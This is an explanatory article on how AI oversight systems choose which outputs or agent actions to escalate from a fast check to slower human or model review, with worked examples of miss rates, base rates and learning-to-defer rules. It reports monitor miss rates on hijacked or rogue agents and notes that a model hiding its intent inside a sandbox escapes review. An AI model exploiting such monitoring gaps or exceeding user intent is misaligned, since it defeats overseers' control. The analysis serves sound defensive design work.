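# Deferring AI outputs to slower checks under limited review time

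## What is being decided, and how harms get through

Companies that deploy AI systems often check outputs before they take effect, such as a reply before the user reads it or a command before the computer runs it. Checking every item carefully costs too much and takes too long, so companies usually run a quick automatic test on everything and have a stronger model or a person review some of the items more slowly. Someone then has to decide which items get the slower review, how long they may wait for it, and what happens to those not reviewed in time. Research on these questions comes from machine learning, statistics and computer security, and much of it predates language models.

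Suppose a user tells a coding agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands) to clean up old branches, and the agent proposes a command that would delete branches from the team's shared repository. A fast classifier can pass or flag the command in a fraction of a second. A model that reasons through the session first would need seconds, and a person would need minutes, mostly to find out whose branches these are. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a nearly identical incident, adapted from the company's internal log, and the safeguard now in place. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For most other actions, a filter instructed to err on the side of blocking outputs a single token, yes or no. The model goes over the same input again with step-by-step reasoning only if the filter flags the action.

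An *output* is one item to be judged, which can be a reply, part of a reply, or an action an agent proposes. The *fast check* runs on every output and gives it a risk score. The *slow check* runs on only some outputs. A stronger model or a human reviewer performs it, so it is more accurate but takes more compute or reviewer time. To *escalate* an output (much of the literature uses *defer*) is to send it to the slow check instead of deciding on the fast check alone. The *escalation rate* is the share of all outputs that are escalated. The *review budget* is the amount of slow checking available per unit of time, measured in reviewer minutes or compute.

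The *deadline* is the longest an output may wait for a decision, and the *late share* is the share of escalated outputs whose review has not begun by then. If no decision arrives, the system takes a *default action*, either releasing the escalated output or withholding it. Claude Code withholds by default. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it denies a command when the company's server returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out.

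A boundary on what an AI may do can decide what gets escalated, without any score. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and a separate reviewer agent checks requests to step outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, 720 went to the reviewer, and the reviewer denied 7. The escalation rate was 7.2%, and the sandbox's boundary alone determined it.

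### Counting the errors

Take an invented service that produces 10,000 outputs an hour, 10 of them harmful. Its fast check flags 100 outputs, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the service escalates everything the fast check flags. Human reviewers spend 2 minutes on each and recognise 90% of the harms they see. (That may be generous. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers clicking through permission prompts stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.)

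| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and escalated | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,898 | 9,900 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful outputs that get released. For the fast check alone, it is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that a check flags or blocks, here 92 out of 9,990, or 0.92%. Each rate is calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends on how common harm is.

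Researchers who study abstaining models usually report a different pair of measures. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that the system decides without escalation, 99% here. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those outputs, 2 in 9,900, or about 0.02%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, which fits because nobody looks at these outputs again. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, point out that a low selective risk means little on its own, because a system can achieve it by answering almost nothing.

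When harms are rare, selective risk can also make a system that answers nearly everything look safer than it is. If the service ran no checks and released all 10,000 outputs, its selective risk would still be only 0.1%. Even a selective risk of 0.02% can mean missing a fifth of the harms, so anyone judging a safety check should ask for the miss rate.

### Moving the threshold

The fast check gives each output a score and flags those above a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold makes the check flag more outputs, both harmful and harmless, so it misses fewer harms but raises more false alarms. If the service flags nothing, all 10 harms go through and it needs no reviewers. If it flags everything, the fast check misses nothing, but reviewers face 20,000 minutes of work every hour, enough for about 333 people working without breaks.

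The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful outputs flagged against the false alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains the curve for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The curve always runs from the corner where the check flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A dip in the curve indicates a faulty detector, because choosing at random between two better thresholds would outperform it. The area under the curve is a common summary, equal to 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

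*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) gives a real pair of points for AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With a threshold set on training data, the monitor missed 23% of attacked sessions and flagged 17% of sessions without an attack. Under its own decision rule, which flags more sessions, it missed 15% and flagged 22%.

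Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a classical statistical result to guards on agent actions. The result is that, for a single decision, no rule or combination of rules can beat the best curve possible with the information available. A slow check can do better than a fast one when it has more information, as when a reviewer looks up who owns the branches. It can also do better with the same information, because the fast check's score may fall well short of the best curve for what it reads. Claude Code seems to be a case of this, since both stages read the same input and only one of them reasons about it.

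### Three ways through

A harmful output can reach the world by three routes, and they add up:

missed harms = harms never escalated + harms escalated but released at the deadline + harms reviewed and wrongly passed

In the example, with no delays, the fast check leaves 2 of the 10 harms unflagged each hour. Reviewers see the other 8 and wrongly pass 10% of them, or 0.8 an hour on average. The whole system's miss rate is therefore 28% (2.8 of 10).

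The same thing as a formula: let *e* be the share of harmful outputs that the system escalates, *d* the share of those that it releases at the deadline, and *r* the share that reviewers recognise among those they see. Then

system miss rate = (1 − *e*) + *ed* + *e*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *e*(1 − *d*)*r*

With *e* = 0.8, *d* = 0 and *r* = 0.9, this gives 0.28 again. The short form multiplies the three success probabilities because the system has to escalate a harm, get to it in time and recognise it in order to stop it. Perfect reviewers would reduce the missed harms in the example from 2.8 to 2, while a perfect fast check with the same reviewers would reduce them to 1.

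*r* has to be the rate at which reviewers recognize the harms that get escalated. If the fast check mostly catches blatant cases, *r* will look high, but it may fall when a lower threshold brings in subtler cases that reviewers are worse at recognizing.

If the default action is to withhold, the deadline term drops to zero, but the service also withholds harmless outputs. These make up 92 of every 100 outputs escalated in the example and would make up most of those withheld.

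The identity is useful for interpreting other people's results. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The one-token filter missed 6.6% of them and the full two-stage system missed 17%. By subtraction, the reasoning stage wrongly passed about 10% of all the harmful actions, more than the filter failed to escalate. It recognised about 89% of the harms that reached it, close to the invented reviewers' 90%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the filter missed 1.8% and the whole system 5.7%, so there too the reasoning stage missed more than the filter did. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases; sampling error would allow anything from about 9% to 30%.

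Codex has a different weakness. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent may act inside the sandbox in ways the reviewer never sees. Those harms belong to the never-escalated term, so improving the reviewer would not reduce them. They are also the hardest to count, because an unreviewed output gets no verdict. The OpenAI team measured recall on synthetic cases partly because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

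### Three research lines

Researchers in selective classification study when a model should abstain. Yu and Liu trace the field to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are known, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who grounded it in learning theory in 2010. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, applied it to modern networks. The user sets a tolerable selective risk and a confidence level, and the method looks for a selection rule that meets the target while keeping coverage as high as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes three versions of the problem, which assign a penalty to each abstention, bound the improvement in risk, or bound coverage. Bounded coverage is the closest to a fixed review budget. This research mostly doesn't address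 what happens to the rejected cases.

Learning to defer also takes into account the expert who receives those cases. The decision depends on whether this particular expert would do better than the model on this particular case, so a case that is hard for both may not be worth sending. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) credits the founding formulations to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the model and the deferral rule together. Later researchers learned the rule for a model that was already fixed. Most of this work uses a fixed labelled training set and doesn't include a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* adds one, so each deferral lengthens the wait for later ones, but it makes the simplifying assumption that the experts are always right.

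A *cascade* is a chain of checks in which each stage passes only the outputs it flags to a stage that uses more computation. Cascades were originally meant to save time by running the slower model only when it was worth running. A well-known early example is the face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. Quick tests first rejected most patches of an image, and slower tests ran only on the few that might contain a face. Claude Code's filter and reasoning stage form a two-stage cascade. The danger in any cascade is that an early rejection is final, so if a quick test discards a patch that contains a face, no later test will examine it.

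### Why rare harms make it hard

The example's fast check has a false alarm rate below 1%, and still 92 of the 100 outputs it flags are harmless. Nothing has gone wrong with it. There are 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one, and a small share of a huge group outnumbers a large share of a tiny one. The share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful is called precision, and with *p* for the share of all outputs that are harmful, *m* for the fast check's miss rate and *f* for its false alarm rate,

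precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

which comes to 8% here.

Axelsson made this point about intrusion detection in 1999. He imagined a small installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he expected nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do.

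Published test results tend not to show the problem. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The ROC curve doesn't show the problem either, because it is the same at any prevalence. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an area under the curve of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of sessions. At 0.1%, the rate in the invented service, its precision falls to 0.4%. If it replaced the service's fast check, it would flag over 1,900 outputs an hour and occupy 64 reviewers.

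Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of harmless sessions.

*StepShield* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its language-model judge caught 95.4% of rogue agent runs with a false alarm rate of 5.6%, so about 60% of its alerts were real. But 8.1% of the runs in that test set were rogue. The paper calls that share realistic, and it may be for some deployments, but if 0.1% of runs were rogue, only about 1.7% of the same judge's alerts would be real.

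False alarms take up most of the review budget. The invented service needs 200 reviewer minutes an hour, and 184 of them are spent on harmless outputs. If harms became half as common, the fast check would still flag about 96 outputs an hour, so reviewers would be almost as busy but would catch half as many harmful outputs. Halving the false alarm rate would free 92 minutes an hour, enough to review another 46 of the 9,900 outputs that the fast check let through. Only 2 of those 9,900 are harmful.

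## Choosing which outputs to escalate when review is limited

Reviewers at the invented service have time for 100 outputs an hour, and the service picks those 100 by score alone. This method ignores how bad each harm would be and how long each review would take, which would be fine if every harm were equally bad and every review took 2 minutes. But a mistaken command may waste a minute of someone's time or destroy a customer database, and a reviewer may need 10 minutes to find out which. Some outputs are also so likely to be harmful that the system should block them without review.

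### The rule for one output

Take a single output whose probability of being harmful is *h*. Its severity *s* is the loss if it is harmful and the system releases it, and *b* is the loss from blocking it if it is harmless. A review takes *t* minutes, and each minute has a price λ, which for now is just a given number. As before, reviewers recognise a share *r* of the harms they see. To keep the algebra short, assume they never block anything harmless. The expected costs of the three options are then

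release: *hs*

block: (1 − *h*)*b*

escalate: λ*t* + *h*(1 − *r*)*s*

and the system should take the cheapest. If there were no reviewers, it would block whenever *h* exceeded *b*/(*s* + *b*), which is 1% for a harm 99 times as costly as a wrongful block. Escalating beats both automatic options when

[min(*hs*, (1 − *h*)*b*) − *h*(1 − *r*)*s*] / *t* > λ

The bracketed term is the benefit of review, which equals the loss from the better automatic decision minus the harm that reviewers would still let through. It is small at both ends of the scale, because releasing the output causes almost no loss when *h* is near 0, and blocking it causes almost none when *h* is near 1.

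Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to decide is a special case in which every review carries the same loss, *c* = λ*t*, the reviewer is always right, and either kind of error carries a loss of 1. The condition for escalating reduces to min(*h*, 1 − *h*) > *c*, so the system releases below *c*, blocks above 1 − *c* and escalates in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying this rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold *h* falls on, not its exact value. With *c* = 0.2, for example, the system blocks an output at 0.88 just as it blocks one at 0.96. Once *c* reaches 0.5, the system escalates nothing, because a coin toss would have no greater expected loss than a review.

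With unequal error costs, the escalation band runs from *c*/*s* to 1 − *c*/*b*. If a review costs 1, a wrongful block 5 and a released harm 50, the system should escalate every output with a probability of harm between 2% and 80%. If reviewers recognise only 90% of harms, the lower limit rises to just 2.2%, but the upper limit falls to 40%. Above 40%, the review and the harms that reviewers would wrongly pass together cost more than the wrongful blocks they would prevent. The recognition rate, *r*, may also differ between reviewers and kinds of case, and a deferral rule trained on reviewers' past errors can account for this.

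### Where the price comes from

Chow took the cost of a review as given, which suits a service that buys reviews one at a time for a fee. A team on shift has a fixed number of minutes, and the company pays for them however the team uses them. The real loss from spending a minute on one output is the harm that another output does because it didn't get that minute. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object on these grounds to the fixed cost that most research on learning to defer assumes. They replace it with a "shadow price of capacity", which in their model also changes with the queue.

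The time limit determines λ, the penalty for each minute of review. We want to choose an action for every output that minimizes total expected loss while keeping reviews within *T* minutes. Lagrange's method removes the limit and adds λ times the minutes used to the loss. For any given λ, the rule above can then be applied to each output separately. At λ = 0 the system escalates every output that a review would improve, and as λ rises it escalates fewer. The right λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the one at which expected use equals *T*. No other plan that fits within *T* minutes can have a lower expected loss, because it would also have a lower sum of loss and λ times the minutes used, and the rule already minimizes that sum.

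If reviewers have time for everything worth reviewing, the multiplier on review time is zero. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same property to select outputs under several limits at once, where any limit that doesn't bind has a multiplier of zero.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best policy in selective classification is to abstain when expected loss exceeds a threshold, whether the designer sets a fixed penalty for each abstention, as Chow did, or caps the number of abstentions, as a fixed budget does. To fill the cap, the designer may need to choose randomly among outputs exactly at the threshold.

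The cutoff for escalation, measured in harms prevented per minute of review, also equals what one more minute would prevent. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts that Chow found the same relationship for his own rule. When the error rate is plotted against the rejection rate, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold there, and the curve flattens as rejections increase. In the invented service, 200 minutes of review prevent 7.2 harms, or one every 28 minutes. Reviewing the other 9,900 outputs would take 19,800 minutes and prevent 1.8 more, or one every 11,000 minutes. If the score ranks outputs correctly, the yield of the next minute lies between those two rates. A manager deciding whether to hire another reviewer needs the yield of the next minute, because the 28-minute average will make hiring look too attractive.

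### The best use of a score

If all harms are equally severe, all reviews take equally long, and the system releases whatever it doesn't review, the remaining problem is how to use scores to choose which outputs to review. Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved the equivalent problem for statistical tests in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Their lemma uses the likelihood ratio, which is how common an observation is among harmful outputs divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Among rules that flag at most a given share of harmless outputs, flagging every output whose ratio is above a cutoff catches the largest share of harmful ones.

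The reasoning compares how many harmful outputs a rule catches with how many false alarms it raises. Suppose one score value occurs in 4% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones, a ratio of 40, and another occurs in 6% and 1%, a ratio of 6. If a rule that flags only outputs with the second value instead flagged nine-tenths of those and every output with the first value, it would lose 0.6% of all harmful outputs and gain 4%, with the same false alarm rate.

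The odds that an output is harmful are its likelihood ratio times the odds for outputs in general, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by *h*. The same ranking is best when the limit is on total reviews. The score need not be a probability, because any rescaling that keeps the order leads to the same choices, but the order has to be right. For guards on agent actions, Ray states that a simple threshold is best if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio. If a classifier gave its highest scores to harmless security manuals, it would be better to escalate a band of outputs scoring just below them.

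The lemma covers one limit, and real services have several. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, extend it to a system that can give any of several answers or defer to an expert, under any number of limits on average quantities. For each output and each possible decision, the designer estimates the gain and how much the decision uses up of each limited quantity. When all the limits bind, the best policy picks the decision with the largest

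gain − *k*₁ × (use of the first quantity) − *k*₂ × (use of the second) − …

where the *k*s are fixed prices, the same for every output. For review minutes, *k* is the λ of the previous section. A cap on the share of harmless outputs that the system blocks works like an addition to *b*, and a cap on the miss rate works like an addition to *s*. An operator who can't say what a wrongful block costs may still be able to say how many are tolerable, and can let the price follow from that.

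With a single limit, the right penalty is easy to find, because use of the limited resource falls steadily as the penalty rises. With several limits, Charusaie and Samadi's algorithm searches exhaustively over combinations of penalties. It also needs to break ties at random. The two prove that without randomness, finding the best policy under a review budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Their experiments, on predicting reoffending and income, tested fairness limits, so only the theorem supports the review-budget case.

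### Four outputs and eleven minutes

In the next example, harms are no longer all alike, and neither are reviews. Four outputs are waiting, reviewers have 11 minutes, and they recognise 90% of harms. For now the system can only review an output or release it. The harm averted by a review is 0.9 × *h* × *s*.

| Output | Probability of harm | Severity | Minutes | Harm averted | Averted per minute |
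|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 0.05 | 1,000 | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Ranking by harm averted per minute puts B and D first. Reviewing them takes all 11 minutes and averts 48.6 units of harm. Any cutoff between 2.25 and 3.6 units per minute gives the same selection. Ranking by probability puts C and A first, which leaves 8 minutes, too few for B. The reviewers take D instead, avert 8.9 units in total, and leave 7 minutes unused.

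Ranking by value per minute can also fail. If B's probability were 0.02, its review would avert 18, or 1.8 a minute, and B would rank third. Reviewers would take D and A, not have enough time left for B, and avert the same 8.9, although reviewing B and D would have averted 21.6. This is an example of the knapsack problem, which is how to choose whole items to fit a limited space. The usual safeguard is to compare the ranked selection with the single most valuable item and take whichever is worth more. With a hundred 2-minute reviews an hour, no single output uses enough of the budget for this to matter much.

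Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. They multiplied the risk that an answer was wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divided by the effort of review, which was the same for all answers. With time to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and their ranking left 60.0%, so the two were about equally good at finding errors. When an error counted as removed only if the evidence allowed a reviewer to correct it, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 72% under theirs. But this measure doesn't count it as a success when a reviewer withholds a wrong answer they can't correct. A safety reviewer can usually block such an answer, so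 much of the advantage might disappear in safety review. Their ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because in this benchmark those were harder to correct.

Now suppose the system blocks outputs. Wrongly blocking A, C or D causes a loss of 5 each. B is an update to a production database, and wrongly blocking it causes a loss of 100 because it holds up many people.

| Output | Cost of releasing | Cost of blocking | Harm left after review | Benefit of review per minute | Decision |
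|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Block |
| B | 50 | 95 | 5 | 4.5 | Review |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 | Block |
| D | 4 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | Review |

C has the highest probability of harm, and the system should block it without review. Reviewing C would reduce expected loss by 0.41, but it would take a minute from reviewing D, where that minute reduces expected loss by 3.6. The same applies to A. The expected loss over all four outputs falls from 11.3 to 8.4, with no extra review time.

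This depends on the loss from wrongly blocking B. If that were also 5, the loss from blocking B would be 4.75, which is less than the 5.0 of harm that reviewers would miss. The system should then block B, and the 10 minutes this saves are more than enough to review A, C and D. Review time is no longer scarce, so C should be reviewed after all. C itself hasn't changed, so deciding whether to review an output requires knowing what else is waiting.

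If blocking B carries the lower loss of 5.0, reviewing it has no value even when reviewers have nothing else to do. If a reviewer passes B, the chance that it is harmful falls from 5% to about 0.52%. At a severity of 1,000, the expected loss from releasing B is then 5.2, which is still more than the loss from blocking it, so the system should block B whatever the reviewer says. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove the general result that the value of consulting a person equals the extra loss expected from keeping the automatic decision regardless of the answer. That value is zero if no possible answer would change the decision.

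### Comparing the common rules

Many systems escalate the outputs most likely to be harmful. This is optimal under the conditions of the Neyman–Pearson section, where all harms are alike, all reviews are alike, and every unreviewed output is released. If the system can also block outputs without review, those most likely to be harmful need review least, because it can block them.

Escalating the *most uncertain* outputs, those with *h* nearest 0.5, avoids that waste. This rule is optimal if both kinds of error are equally bad, all reviews take the same time, and reviewers are equally accurate on every output. If a missed harm is far worse than a wrongful block, the difficult decisions are at much lower values of *h*, and the rule uses review time on outputs that the system should block without review. When harms are rare, nearly every output has *h* below 0.5, so the two rules mostly pick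 the same outputs.

Chow's rule uses two fixed thresholds, which are optimal when reviews are always available and each carries a known penalty. A review team of fixed size may run out of time on a busy day and be idle on a quiet one. *MOBA* (2019) credits Pietraszek with the version that limits abstentions instead of assigning them a penalty. In both versions, the thresholds suit only one combination of severity and review time, so a service with several kinds of output needs a separate pair for each kind.

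The *greatest expected benefit per minute* rule covers all these cases except the knapsack problem, but it requires estimates of everything in the formula. Shah and colleagues measured how much the extra estimates help, using an X-ray classifier and five radiologists who had each read 500 chest images for five conditions. Each rule chose 20% of the images to escalate without using the radiologist's answers, and the other radiologists' majority opinion served as the truth. The table gives the average gain per image over using no radiologist, on a scale where an ordinary correct decision scores 1.

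| Rule | Errors cost the same | Missed disease costs 5 times as much | False alarm costs 5 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected benefit | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Nearest the point where the decision flips | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Most uncertain | 0.144 | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| Where the radiologist adds most information | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

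The middle column most resembles a safety check. In that column, choosing the cases nearest the flipping point worked almost as well as the full calculation, and it requires no model of the reviewer. This simpler rule did less well in a larger comparison with eight radiologists and six classifiers, some of them trained on other hospitals' images, where it gained 0.125 and the full calculation gained 0.156. In the last column, review was rarely worthwhile, because the classifier was rarely confident enough to diagnose disease and the radiologists' answers rarely changed that. Among the cases where classifier and radiologist disagreed most, 97% had an estimated review value of zero.

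### Wrong probabilities and guessed severities

A fast check that ranks outputs well may still give poor probabilities. This doesn't matter when all outputs have the same severity and review time, because only the order counts. But once the system multiplies each probability by a severity, errors in the probabilities can change the order, and small probabilities are the hardest to estimate. Suppose D's true probability of harm is 0.2% and the fast check puts it at 2%. Reviewing D would avert only 0.36, and in the version without blocking, that minute would be better spent on C. A team could look for this error in 500 labelled outputs like D, of which about 1 would be harmful at 0.2% and about 10 at 2%, but few teams have that many for each kind of output. Ranking makes the problem worse, because the outputs most likely to reach the top are those for which the system overestimates the benefit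 of review.

Errors in confidence scores also affect fixed thresholds. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, and describes an alternative that picks the threshold from the ROC curve. Shah and colleagues tested a systematic error in a simulation by multiplying or dividing the model's odds by about 2.7. Their method had never assigned a positive value to a worthless review before the change, but afterwards it did so for about half of the worthless reviews in one setting and none in another. The effect depended on whether the error pushed cases across the point where the decision changes.

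The obvious remedy is calibration, which means adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 2% of outputs rated 2% likely to be harmful actually are. The designer should calibrate separately for each kind of output, using traffic like the system's own, and check the results especially near the thresholds. Shah and colleagues caution that a lower overall calibration error doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes near the thresholds.

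Severities are harder to estimate, because no amount of traffic will reveal them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The model called 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more, and Turan chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge. Still, if people disagree this much about what counts as risky, *h* partly reflects whose labels trained the fast check.

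Turan also set the penalty for allowing a catastrophic action at 50 times that for a false alarm, and found that escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. With that ratio, escalating is better whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%. At 10 to 1, the threshold would be 10%. Turan acknowledges that the ratio was a choice and that a less extreme one would change the result.

Misjudging how much worse one error is than the other can lose most of the benefit of a good ranking. Shah and colleagues ranked their X-rays as if both errors were equally bad, then scored the results with missed disease counted as five times worse. With 20% of cases reviewed, this ranking selected none of the cases that the correct ranking selected. It achieved about a third less gain than that one and did only slightly better than random selection.

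Only the ratios between losses matter, so a designer can ask the people responsible how many wrongful blocks they would accept to stop one leaked password, without putting a figure on the leak itself. It also helps to calculate how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. In the version without blocking, reviewing B and D would still be best if B's severity were anything above 118 instead of 1,000, or if D's were 45 instead of 200. If the selection does change within the range that people find plausible, they should settle the disagreement before the system goes live, so that it isn't decided by whoever enters the number.

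Some designers sort outputs into tiers instead of assigning numerical severities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy, send people those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence, and limit each reviewer's load in each tier. This protects the top tier from bad severity estimates in other tiers. But separate limits can leave the last minute of review in one tier averting ten times as much harm as the last minute in another. Moving reviewers to the first tier would then reduce total harm, though the designer has to decide whether the severity estimates are good enough to justify the move.

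## Training the deferral rule on reviewers' own errors

The calculations so far used the same reviewer recognition rate for every kind of harm. Real reviewers recognise some kinds better than others, and they may be weakest where the fast check is least confident. Suppose they recognise 90% of destructive commands but only 30% of subtly wrong medical advice. A command has an 8% chance of being harmful and a piece of advice 16%, both have a severity of 50, and the service releases whatever it doesn't review. A threshold on the fast check's score puts the advice first, but reviewing the advice averts only 0.16 × 50 × 0.3 = 2.4 units of harm, while reviewing the command averts 0.08 × 50 × 0.9 = 3.6.

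Learning to defer corrects for this by training the deferral rule on the errors of the expert, which can be a human reviewer or a stronger model.

### The loss and the best rule

If the system decides an output itself, it pays for the model's error. If it defers, it pays for the expert's error plus a cost *c* for asking. With *D* = 1 when it defers and 0 when it doesn't, the loss on one output is

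(1 − *D*) × (model's error) + *D* × (expert's error + *c*)

and the aim of training is the lowest average loss. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, use this form, which keeps the expert's error separate from the cost of asking. Without the expert's error, it becomes Chow's problem again. The best rule for a given model is to defer when

expected model error − expected expert error ≥ *c*

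where *c* plays the part of the price of review time.

If a flagged output has an 8% chance of being harmful, the model's best guess is "harmless", which is wrong 8% of the time. A reviewer who recognises 90% of harms and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless outputs is wrong 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 1.7% of the time, so deferring is worthwhile if *c* is below 6.3%. A more cautious reviewer, who recognises the same share of harms but wrongly blocks 10% of harmless outputs, is wrong 10% of the time, so the system shouldn't defer to that person even if *c* is zero. This conclusion depends on counting both errors equally. If a missed harm is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block, the model's expected loss is 0.8 and the cautious reviewer's is 0.17. A safety team that trains a deferral rule on plain accuracy could therefore route cases away from its most cautious reviewers.

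When several experts are available, the system compares its own best answer with the best expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, a 2026 paper, points out that the best action depends only on the probability of the most likely label and the value of the most useful expert.

### A loss that training can follow

Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their parameters, each in a direction that reduces the loss. The deferral loss provides no such direction, because a small adjustment usually changes no decisions and leaves the loss flat, and when a decision does flip, the loss jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that this makes minimising the loss directly intractable for most families of models.

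Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if pushing it towards its lowest possible value also pushes the deferral loss towards its own. Consistency is a guarantee about the limit, and it assumes a model flexible enough to represent any rule.

Much of the later work builds on a surrogate from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They treat "defer" as one more label beside the ordinary ones. The network gives every label a positive share, and the shares add up to 1. The loss on a training example is

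−log(share of the true label) − [expert was right] × log(share of "defer")

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose that among outputs of some kind 70% are harmful, and the reviewer is right on 80%. Training then drives the shares of "harmful", "harmless" and "defer" towards 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, each divided by their sum of 1.8. That gives 39%, 17% and 44%, so the system defers. If the reviewer were right on only 60%, "harmful" would have the largest share and the system would decide for itself. In general "defer" comes out on top when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best guess, which is the optimal rule with no cost for asking.

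An alternative is to train a classifier and a separate model of the expert, then defer to the expert when the expert model is more confident than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag compared this approach with their own on small photographs in ten classes, using a simulated expert who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, their method reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate models 62.3%. With the full training set, their method's lead averaged only about 1 point across experts of varying skill.

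Joint training can also let a small classifier concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against joint training because experts might be unavailable, and a classifier trained to leave certain cases to people will do badly when it has to decide them. A safety check faces that situation whenever its reviewers fall behind.

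According to Mao and colleagues, Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that the 2020 surrogate, though consistent, can also miss a perfect rule even when the chosen family of models contains one. Later surrogates avoid this problem.

### Leaving the model fixed

A company with a deployed language model will rarely want to retrain it just to add a deferral rule, and it may not have access to the weights. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, a 2025 monograph, describes a two-stage alternative in which the designer trains the model as usual, then freezes it and trains only the function that assigns cases. Mao and colleagues treat the frozen model as one more expert, so the function assigns each case to the expert with the lowest expected cost.

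A simpler way to do the second stage is to train a predictor of whether the reviewer will be right on a given output and compare its estimate with the model's calibrated probability. This avoids the specially designed surrogates, and the little evidence from real readers is favorable.

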